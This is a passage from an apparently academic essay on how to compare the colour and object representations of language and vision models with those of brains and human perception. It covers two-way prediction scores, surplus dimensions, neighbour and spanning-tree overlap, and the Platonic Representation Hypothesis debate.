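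Brouwer and Heeger's eight hues can go round a circle in 2,520 orders, if rotations and reflections are ignored. The first two components of activity in V4 showed the right order, which would happen by chance once in 2,520 tries. Brouwer and Heeger examined several visual areas, but that raises the chance of a match only slightly. Searching many planes within one area raises it much more. Thirty components provide 435 planes, and 41 of the 2,520 orders have at most one hue out of place. If the hues fell in random order in each plane, about seven planes would show a ring with at most one hue out of place. The rings found in V1 only after a search are therefore much weaker evidence than the one in V4.

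## What the model's other dimensions do to the match

A colour ring can pass all these tests and still be a small part of what a model represents. People who think a matching part is enough regard the model's other dimensions as harmless additions, while holists regard at least some of them as real differences between the model and a person. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when comparing image-recognition networks with brains, because a network might contain everything a brain area represents and much more. Some now measure the excess by predicting the network's activity from the brain's, as well as the brain's from the network's.

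### Forward and reverse prediction

In forward prediction, a researcher shows the same images to a network and an animal, then predicts each recorded neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the network. The score is the share of variance that the predictions explain on new images, averaged over the neurons. Reverse prediction uses the neurons' responses to predict the activation of each unit in the network.

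An embedding should give a high forward score and a low reverse score. If the layer contains all the brain area's dimensions, weighted sums of its units can isolate them and cancel everything else. In reverse, no weighted sum of neurons can predict the layer's extra dimensions, because nothing in the brain area varies along them.

Suppose that a model has ten independent dimensions of equal variance and a brain has only three of them. The model predicts all three of the brain's dimensions perfectly, so the forward score is 1. The brain predicts three of the model's ten dimensions perfectly and the other seven not at all, so the reverse score is 0.3. Their harmonic mean is

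$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.3}{1+0.3}\approx 0.46.$$

The ordinary average would be 0.65. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so it penalises a lopsided match.

By this measure, a perfect colour ring in a language model would score close to zero. If the ring filled two of 4,096 equally active dimensions, the forward score would be 1, the reverse score about 0.0005 and their harmonic mean about 0.001. A holist might think the low score is right, but someone who thinks a matching part is enough would say that only the forward score matters.

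Even a perfect forward score shows less than an isometric embedding would, because the weighted sums can stretch some directions, shrink others, and draw on many units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) warns that models with equal scores may therefore capture different aspects of the brain's responses or encode them in different formats. In its tests on V1, a random network narrowed the gap with a trained one only when hundreds of units could contribute to each prediction.

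A three-dimensional brain is an unrealistic assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people's visual areas spread information about natural scenes over a very large number of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. A brain may therefore also have dimensions that a model lacks, which would lower the forward score.

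### Vision models and macaque neurons

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, applied both tests to the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Networks that explained about half the variance in IT responses often contained units that IT activity could not predict. Predictions between different monkeys' neurons were similarly accurate in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the main test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic versions.

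Muzellec and Kar (2025) call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those that it predicts badly "unique". In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, they found that the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. This favours the view that a matching part is enough, at least for explaining behaviour, but it doesn't show that the unique units have no function. Kar thinks that networks solve visual tasks partly by strategies the brain may not use, in which case some of the unique units help the network solve those tasks.

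In *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that making networks larger, or training them to do better at a single task, tends to raise the forward score and lower the reverse score. Larger networks would show this pattern if they kept the brain's dimensions and added others. In the earlier example, a model with twenty dimensions instead of ten would have a reverse score of 0.15. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives can improve both scores.

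### Too few neurons

Some of the gap between the two directions could arise because researchers can read every unit in a network but record only a small sample of the neurons in IT. Suppose the brain in the example had all ten dimensions, but the recorded neurons responded to only three. The scores would again be 1 and 0.3, even though the two systems had the same dimensions.

Muzellec and Kar take the symmetry between monkeys to confirm that the mismatch is genuine. Symmetry alone can't rule out the sampling explanation, because two samples of similar size from similar brains should predict each other about equally well, even if both miss most of what the brains represent. Kar's description of the results suggests that the same neurons predict another monkey's neurons more accurately than they predict the network's units, which would be better evidence. Even so, electrodes in the same area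 of two monkeys might miss the same dimensions in both.

The problem can also be serious for other measures, such as CKA. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, prove that recording too few neurons systematically lowers CKA scores, because the main directions of variation in the sample differ from those in the full population. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that standard estimates of CKA fell well below 1 even when the true similarity was perfect.

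That study also corrected for sampling and compared the same area in different animals. Similarity was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and only 0.3 in IT. Individual animals therefore differ considerably in IT, the area that Muzellec and Kar studied, and it would be unreasonable to expect a network to match it perfectly.

### Using other brains as the standard

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. A researcher would measure the distance from the model to each animal and the distances between the animals, then test whether the model-to-animal distances tend to be larger. With only two or three animals, this test could easily miss a real difference.

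This standard lets holists avoid requiring an isomorphism that no two people would meet. A model could have surplus dimensions, as long as they made it no more different from a person than people are from one another. But how close models come to meeting the standard depends on the direction of prediction. Feather and colleagues report that for one widely used set of macaque IT recordings, networks' forward scores already reach about 90 per cent of the level between animals. Muzellec and Kar's results suggest that reverse scores are much further behind.

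Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, decide which mappings to allow by looking for the strictest set of functions that still accurately predicts one animal's brain responses from another's. They then use the same functions to map between a model and a brain, in both directions. If one animal can stand in for another under these functions, a good model should be able to do so too.

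For the human scans that Thobani and colleagues analysed, ordinary linear regression worked best. When networks predicted activity in higher visual areas, their scores were too similar to show which was most like the brain. Predicting the networks from brain activity separated them clearly, with higher scores for networks whose training moderately encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to. Thobani and colleagues suggest that predicting a model from the brain can expose spurious features in the model, but they leave the effect of recording too few neurons to future work.

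They also found that a linear map can make two systems look more different than they are. They trained copies of the same network from different random starting points. A linear map predicted one copy from another only moderately well when they compared layers after the activation function, which makes a unit's output a nonlinear function of its input. Just before that function, the same layers were nearly linear transformations of each other. Predictions improved greatly when the mapping inverted the activation function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the function. A low reverse score can therefore come from a nonlinear relation between the two systems rather than from surplus dimensions.

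### Reducing the surplus by training

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to make a network easier to predict from the brain. They used SimCLR, which trains a network on unlabelled pictures by making its activations similar for two altered versions of the same picture. Their 100,000 photographs covered 1,000 object classes.

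During training, they controlled how one layer spread its variance over its dimensions. They assumed that the share held by the $i$-th largest dimension roughly follows

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},$$

so that a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. A penalty pushed $\alpha$ towards a chosen value. They then compared the layer with 168 recording sites in macaque IT, using 3,200 images and averaging each site's responses over 50 presentations.

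The reverse score rose from 12 per cent in the ordinary network to 29 per cent in the networks with the largest $\alpha$, and the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. These figures imply that the forward score fell from roughly 50–60 per cent to about 33 per cent, a large loss, although Kostousov and colleagues describe it as modest. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are rounded and summarise several networks.

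In the tenfold example, a harmonic mean can also give a higher score to a model that lacks part of the brain's structure. Suppose a second model has only two dimensions, both among the brain's three. Its forward score is 0.67 and its reverse score is 1, so their harmonic mean is 0.8. The model that contains all three of the brain's dimensions scores only 0.46 because it has seven others. Someone who thinks a matching part is enough would prefer the larger model, since the brain's structure does not embed in the smaller one, but a holist shouldn't be satisfied with either.

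The experiment shows that training partly causes the surplus dimensions, but it doesn't show that the altered networks represent objects more like monkeys do. A small sample of neurons can predict a layer more easily when the layer's variance lies in fewer dimensions. Kostousov and colleagues corrected their scores for noise in the recordings but not for the number of recording sites. Earlier work found that $\alpha$ is about 1 in the visual cortex, but the harmonic mean kept improving beyond that value, so variance was more concentrated in the best-scoring networks than in the brain. The results come from one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings.

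### Which dimensions a prediction recovers

A forward score is an average, so it can hide which of the brain's dimensions a model predicts. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined this using scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 natural images several times. For each visual area from V1 to V4, they used half of a person's repeated scans to predict the other half, which identified the dimensions of the response that recur reliably. The top three carried almost 89 per cent of the total weight.

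Other people's brains recovered 96 per cent of the leading one of these dimensions, and a weighted average of 87 per cent of the leading ten. In 29 cases, a trained vision model and an untrained one of the same design predicted a visual area almost equally well. In 23 of those cases, the two models differed more in the dimensions they recovered than most pairs of equally accurate brains did. The trained model recovered the dimensions better in 21 of the 23.

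A model might predict people's responses to colour well by capturing lightness while missing hue, but an embedding of the colour map requires both. Nakamura and colleagues add that even recovering every dimension well would not make the whole model brain-like, because their method measures only how much of the brain's structure the model can reproduce.

Dimensions that a model does not share with other models can influence its distances as much as shared ones do. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, took 162 vision models and summarised each one's similarities between 22,248 images with 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models. Rare dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as common ones did, so their effect on a full-space comparison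 can't be assumed to be minor. People could find no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the rarest dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most common. Models with more of the common dimensions better predicted responses in macaque inferior temporal cortex and human similarity judgments.

### From object vision to colour

Most of this evidence concerns how monkeys, and to a lesser extent people, process pictures of objects. None of it measures felt qualities. A neuron's response isn't a judgment that two things look alike, and a dimension that helps predict a response may make no difference to experience.

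The comparison also covers only part of the brain. A network unit that IT can't predict might respond to something that another brain area represents. Similarly, a language model's dimensions for grammar and geography lie outside the colour ring, but people know about grammar and geography too. To find out how much of a model is foreign to us, a holist would have to compare it with everything a person represents, and no set of recordings or judgments is nearly large enough for that.

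Two-way prediction would be easier to apply to colour alone, because the three CIELAB coordinates give a colour's complete position in CIELAB, so there is no problem of unrecorded neurons. The linear map that Abdou and colleagues fitted from BERT's activations to CIELAB coordinates already gives a kind of forward score. For the reverse score, a researcher would predict each of BERT's 1,024 dimensions from the CIELAB coordinates. A low reverse score would show that most of the variation among BERT's vectors for colour words does not follow colour in any simple way.

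### Four kinds of surplus dimension

We can't tell from a low reverse score whether a model's extra dimensions distort the colour ring. Suppose we show two models each of the four hues from the earlier ring, on both a small and a large disc. Each model has the ring's two dimensions and a third. In the "size" model, the third dimension is 0 for small discs and 3 for large ones. In the "hue" model, it is 0 for red and green and 3 for yellow and blue, whatever the disc's size.

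Compared with a brain that has only the ring, both models have a forward score of 1 and a reverse score of 0.67. The reverse score is lower because a linear regression can predict two of the three dimensions from the ring's coordinates, but not the third. The models get the same scores even though discs of the same size form a perfect ring in the size model, while red is always closer to green than to yellow in the hue model.

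Allowing curved mappings would make the scores even more misleading. Hue completely determines the hue model's third dimension, so a flexible enough mapping would raise that model's reverse score to 1. The hue model would then appear to match the brain perfectly in both directions, even though its distances are scrambled. The size model's reverse score would stay at 0.67, because a disc's size can't be predicted from its hue.

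What matters for the ring is how a surplus dimension varies with colour, and whether the model uses it.

| Surplus dimension | Effect on full-space distances between colours | If a matching part is enough | If the whole structure has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant across the colours | None | Harmless | Matters if it changes how colours relate to other things |
| Varies independently of colour | Adds distance, but evenly on average | Harmless | A real difference, unless people have it too |
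| Entangled with colour | Can change which colours are closest | Harmless only if it lies outside colour | A real difference, unless people have it too |
| Unused by later processing | Can be as large as that of any other dimension | Harmless if it lies outside colour | Depends on whether unused structure counts |

Dimensions for grammar and geography were probably almost constant across Singh and Chopra's prompts, so they barely disturbed the colour ring. Neither direction of prediction can detect a constant dimension, because it has no variance to explain. A holist might still care about it. For example, a dimension with one value for every colour and another for every sound would set how far apart colours and sounds are, though it wouldn't help distinguish red from blue.

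An independent dimension can affect an individual comparison more than colour does. In the size model, the squared distance is 9 between a small red disc and a large red one, but only 4 between a small red disc and a small green one. Averaging over sizes restores the human order, with squared distances of 6.5 for neighbouring hues and 8.5 for opposite ones. A researcher can remove this interference by holding the other properties fixed or by averaging over them.

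Brains have independent dimensions too. In macaques, V4 and IT keep information about what an object is partly separate from information about its position and background, and the separation is greater in IT. When researchers mathematically rotated the recorded activity to make the two kinds of information overlap, while preserving its other statistical properties, objects became much harder to identify from it. Vision models that keep these kinds of information in separate directions also tend to predict brain activity and behaviour better, whereas models that discard information about an object's pose or the viewpoint do not. This strengthens the parity argument, because extra information in separate directions makes a model more like a brain.

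Entangled dimensions cause the most trouble for the view that a matching part is enough. That view assumes that whatever the embedding leaves out is not colour. But the third dimension of the hue model changes whenever red changes to yellow, so defenders of the view need a reason to exclude it other than that it distorts the ring. They might have one if the dimension recorded how often each colour word appears in print, since that is a fact about words rather than about how colours look, but their case would be much weaker if it recorded how light or vivid each colour was.

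Researchers need several items of each colour to tell entangled dimensions from independent ones. With a single prompt or patch per colour, any dimension that varies at all will differ between some colours, even if it reflects only how a prompt happened to be worded. A researcher could instead present each colour on many objects, in several sizes and under different lights, then average over everything except colour and measure how much of the variation along each dimension remains.

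Activations alone can't show which dimensions are unused. Any dimension that varies could be unused, whether or not it is entangled with colour. Nakamura and colleagues cite work on "communication subspaces", which found that only a few of one neural population's activity patterns may predict another population's activity. If the hue model's later layers ignored its third dimension, people who think structure counts only when the system uses it would have no reason to count that dimension against the model. Ablating the dimension could test whether later layers use it, but the test would have to cover naming colours as well as comparing them.

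## Whether to compare near neighbours or the whole layout

Two maps of colour can match in which colours are next to each other but differ in the rest of the layout, or have similar overall layouts but different nearest neighbours. So even after a researcher has decided which of a model's dimensions to count, the result may depend on whether they compare each colour's nearest neighbours or all the distances between colours.

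### Shared neighbours and shared links

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared models by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sets of neighbours of item $i$ in the two systems, the overlap for $n$ items is

$$S_{\text{neighbour}}=\frac{|A_1\cap B_1|+|A_2\cap B_2|+\dots+|A_n\cap B_n|}{nk}.$$

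It is 1 when every item has the same neighbours in both systems. Distances matter only for deciding which items count as neighbours.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, wanted a similar measure that would cover the whole layout, so they compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. To build one, a computer goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and links each pair unless a chain of links already connects it. A tree for $n$ items always has $n-1$ links. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links in the two systems, the overlap is

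$$S_{\text{tree}}=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

A link counts as shared even if it is short in one system and long in the other.

### Eight hues on a ring and on a line

Eight hues, from red through orange and yellow round to violet, can be placed evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring hues are $2\sin(\pi/8)\approx 0.765$ apart. If the circle is cut between violet and red, the hues can be laid along a straight line with the same spacing. The line resembles the scale of wavelengths, which has red and violet at opposite ends.

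With two neighbours each, the six hues in the middle of the line have the same neighbours as on the circle. Red's neighbours are orange and violet on the circle but orange and yellow on the line, so it keeps one of the two, and violet also keeps one. The overlap is

$$\frac{6\times 1+2\times\tfrac12}{8}=0.875.$$

The tree for the line consists of its seven short links. The circle has eight equally short links, and its tree must leave one out because all eight would form a loop. If it leaves out the link between violet and red, the spanning-tree overlap is 1. If it leaves out any other link, the overlap is 6/7, or about 0.86. The tie-breaking rule that You and colleagues use would give 6/7 here if red came first in the list of hues and violet last.

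Both scores are far above the 0.29 and 0.25 that random labelling would give on average, even though red and violet are 0.765 apart on the circle and 5.36 apart on the line. RSA, which uses all 28 pairs, gives a rank correlation of 0.64. With more hues, the neighbour score becomes even less sensitive to the break, reaching 0.99 at 100 hues, whereas the RSA score levels off at 0.75.

Near neighbours can also change while the overall layout stays almost the same. If 80 hues are arranged in a circle and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every hue keeps only one of its two nearest neighbours, so the neighbour overlap is 0.5. But no hue has moved far, and the RSA score is about 0.99.

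A neighbour overlap of exactly 1 would guarantee that the eight hues formed a closed ring, because both systems would have to contain every link round the circle. The break barely lowers the score only because the score is an average. A spanning tree can't contain a loop, so even a perfect spanning-tree overlap doesn't show whether a ring closes.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared model of reality. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, well above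 the chance level of about 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1, and they left open how to interpret the gap.

Their theory predicts more than shared neighbours. It concerns networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur together from observations that don't. In an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one caption, such a network gives any two observations $a$ and $b$ vectors with the inner product

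$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. Pictures and captions of the same events would have the same probabilities, so the vision and language networks would have the same inner products apart from the constant, which cancels out of distances. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the hypothesis therefore implies agreement on every distance, but the main evidence for it came from neighbours.

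Huh and colleagues also made layouts of colours, one from how often colours occur together in small photographs and others from language models, roughly following Abdou and colleagues. All of them resembled the CIELAB layout. This is the closest the debate comes to the hue ring. The later studies compare models with one another, mostly on images and captions, rather than with human judgments of qualities, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the scale of the comparison.

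### Agreement on neighbours but not on distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) and calibrated the scores against shuffled pairings. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. For linear CKA, which depends on all the distances, the correlation fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For neighbour overlap, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

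Large-scale similarity was still significant in all 204 pairs, but its growth with ability faded. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the distances between very close items. For most pairs of models, the result was no better than chance. The models therefore matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were.

You and colleagues objected that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is small scale and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is large scale and depends on them, so either difference could explain the results. Spanning-tree overlap separates the two because it covers the whole layout but ignores link lengths. On the same 204 pairs, it was significant every time, generally rose with model size, and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

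They then took distance into account at both scales, by giving each shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by that model's 90th-percentile distance. A smaller $\tau$ is stricter. The table shows how much of each calibrated overlap remained on average.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Spanning-tree overlap remaining |
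|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter weight has to lower the score, so the decline alone proves little. The neighbour figures are about what we would expect if the two models' lengths differed by an average of 16 per cent, with small differences more common than large ones. This estimate is rough because the scores come from the best-matching layers and include a correction for chance. A 16 per cent difference may also be more serious than it sounds, since distances between high-dimensional vectors already tend to be similar.

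The effect of model size also faded. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.91 with no distance requirement, 0.74 when $\tau$ was 1 and 0.29 when $\tau$ was 0.0001. For spanning trees, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then to 0.13. This result is more informative because multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not have changed the correlations.

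Gröger et al. and You et al. agree that shared neighbours survive calibration and become more common in more capable models, but that close agreement on distances doesn't. They disagree about whether any large-scale structure also converges.

### How local the neighbours are

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are not very close to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in increasingly large collections of captioned images. With 15 million images, the ten-neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop was not an inevitable effect of size.

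In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both choose the same picture of a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise found that cluster centres matched better across the two kinds of model than the items within a cluster did.

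Agreement can also rise as the comparison becomes finer. Koepke and colleagues used RSA to compare vision and language models on a standard set of labelled photographs. The scores were 77 to 85 per cent of those between vision models within single categories, but only 51 to 58 per cent across all the photographs.

Colour studies use far fewer items. With the 93 colours Kawakita and colleagues used, ten neighbours would be about 11 per cent of the other colours. A high overlap would show agreement about broad regions of colour space, and testing for finer agreement would require fewer neighbours or more colours.

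Shi and colleagues make a related point about spanning trees. If no two distances are equal, the link between an item and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, such links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the two models' trees. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but there is no established trend between model size and their overlap. So the trees share some large-scale structure, but You and colleagues' evidence that the trees are converging comes largely from nearest neighbours.

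Shi and colleagues also doubt that Gröger and colleagues have ruled out large-scale convergence. CKA has a higher chance score in layers that use more dimensions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if the best match is in another layer. Calibration can therefore lower a larger model's score more just because one of its layers uses more dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but in the Pythia family the change was only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families. Two of those families had only three sizes each, so their trends are weak evidence.

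Such choices can also change neighbour trends. For one model family, rescaling the activations differently reversed the trend with size in both neighbour overlap and CKA.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models agree on the order of all distances and differ only in scale, as they would if one model compressed large distances. They fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never falls. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than the line. The models therefore disagree about which pairs are farther apart.

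### The case for small scale

Fine discrimination gives the firmest evidence about quality structure in people. Picking the odd colour out of three has a right answer, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on how someone uses a rating scale. The detection thresholds described earlier fitted ordinary flat geometry around each colour.

Judgments of larger differences are less orderly. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* cites work in which people did not always find a colour equally similar to two others that were the same distance away. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* presents experimental evidence that a large colour difference feels smaller than the sum of the smaller differences that make it up. The experiment used 320 sets of three colours, with at least 250 responses to each. A model of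 people's choices was accurate only if it allowed for this shrinkage.

Judgments of large differences may also depend more on concepts. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, the influence of colour categories grows with the size of the difference. A green and a blue may therefore seem further apart partly because they belong to different categories. A language model learns how people use those category words, so it could match people's judgments of large differences for reasons that have little to do with how colours look. Judgments of small differences within one category would be a better test.

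Colour blindness gives another reason to compare near neighbours. A discrimination test reveals it directly, whereas colour-blind people's overall similarity ratings agree fairly well with those of people with typical vision. Comparing the whole layout could therefore make the two groups look more alike than they are.

This standard is harder to apply to a machine. People have thresholds because their responses vary from trial to trial, so two very similar reds can be indistinguishable. A language model that reads colour codes receives different text for every colour, so its vectors for two codes will almost always differ. A researcher would instead have to check whether the model's vectors change fastest where human discrimination is finest.

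### The case for large scale

The best-known facts about hue are large-scale. Violet is close to red despite the difference in wavelength, and each hue has an opposite on the far side of the ring. A comparison that missed these facts would not distinguish the human hue ring from a list of wavelengths. Clark's relational description of orange uses both scales, mentioning its neighbours, red and yellow, and its opposite, turquoise.

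Those who favour comparing near neighbours can reply that small steps determine the ring, because if each hue has the right neighbours all the way round, the last link joins violet back to red. Small steps would also determine which hues are opposites if each large difference were the sum of the small ones along the shortest path. But this reply works only if a model agrees completely with people on neighbours, which no model comes close to doing, and large differences are smaller than the sum of the small steps.

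Large-scale judgments also have some structure, even if it isn't that of an ordinary metric space. In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) had people choose the colour that looked midway between two others. In ordinary geometry, the midpoints of the sides of any four-sided figure form a parallelogram, so Ennis and Zaidi could check whether people's midpoints fit together as points in a space should. The result depended on the mental representation people used when judging similarity. Two people, or one person on two occasions, might therefore give different large-scale structures for the same colours without seeing them differently.

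### Order, neighbourhood or magnitude

The exact size of differences is the least secure basis for judging sameness. *Categorical colour geometry* explains that the way lights mix lets us compare the sizes of two colour differences only if they run in parallel directions. The step from pink to red could therefore be twice the step from pink to a slightly deeper pink, but we have no equally clear way to compare it with the step from blue to green.

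Comparing only near neighbours is too weak a test, because the eight hues on a line would nearly pass. Comparing the order of all the distances is better, since that order determines both the nearest neighbours and the spanning tree, while neither of those determines the other. This test also allows large differences to shrink, provided they keep their rank. But some comparisons should count more than others. People clearly judge orange to be closer to red than to green, whereas their ranking of two very large differences in unrelated directions may depend on colour categories or on how they approach the task.

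Most of the evidence on machines concerns the whole layout. On a ring of 14 hues, only 14 of the 91 pairs are neighbours, so an RSA score like Singh and Chopra's mainly reflects the larger differences. The score could be high even if a model put similar greens in the wrong order. Measuring neighbour overlap on the same data would reveal that error. The pair that closes the ring would need to be reported separately so that the average doesn't hide it.
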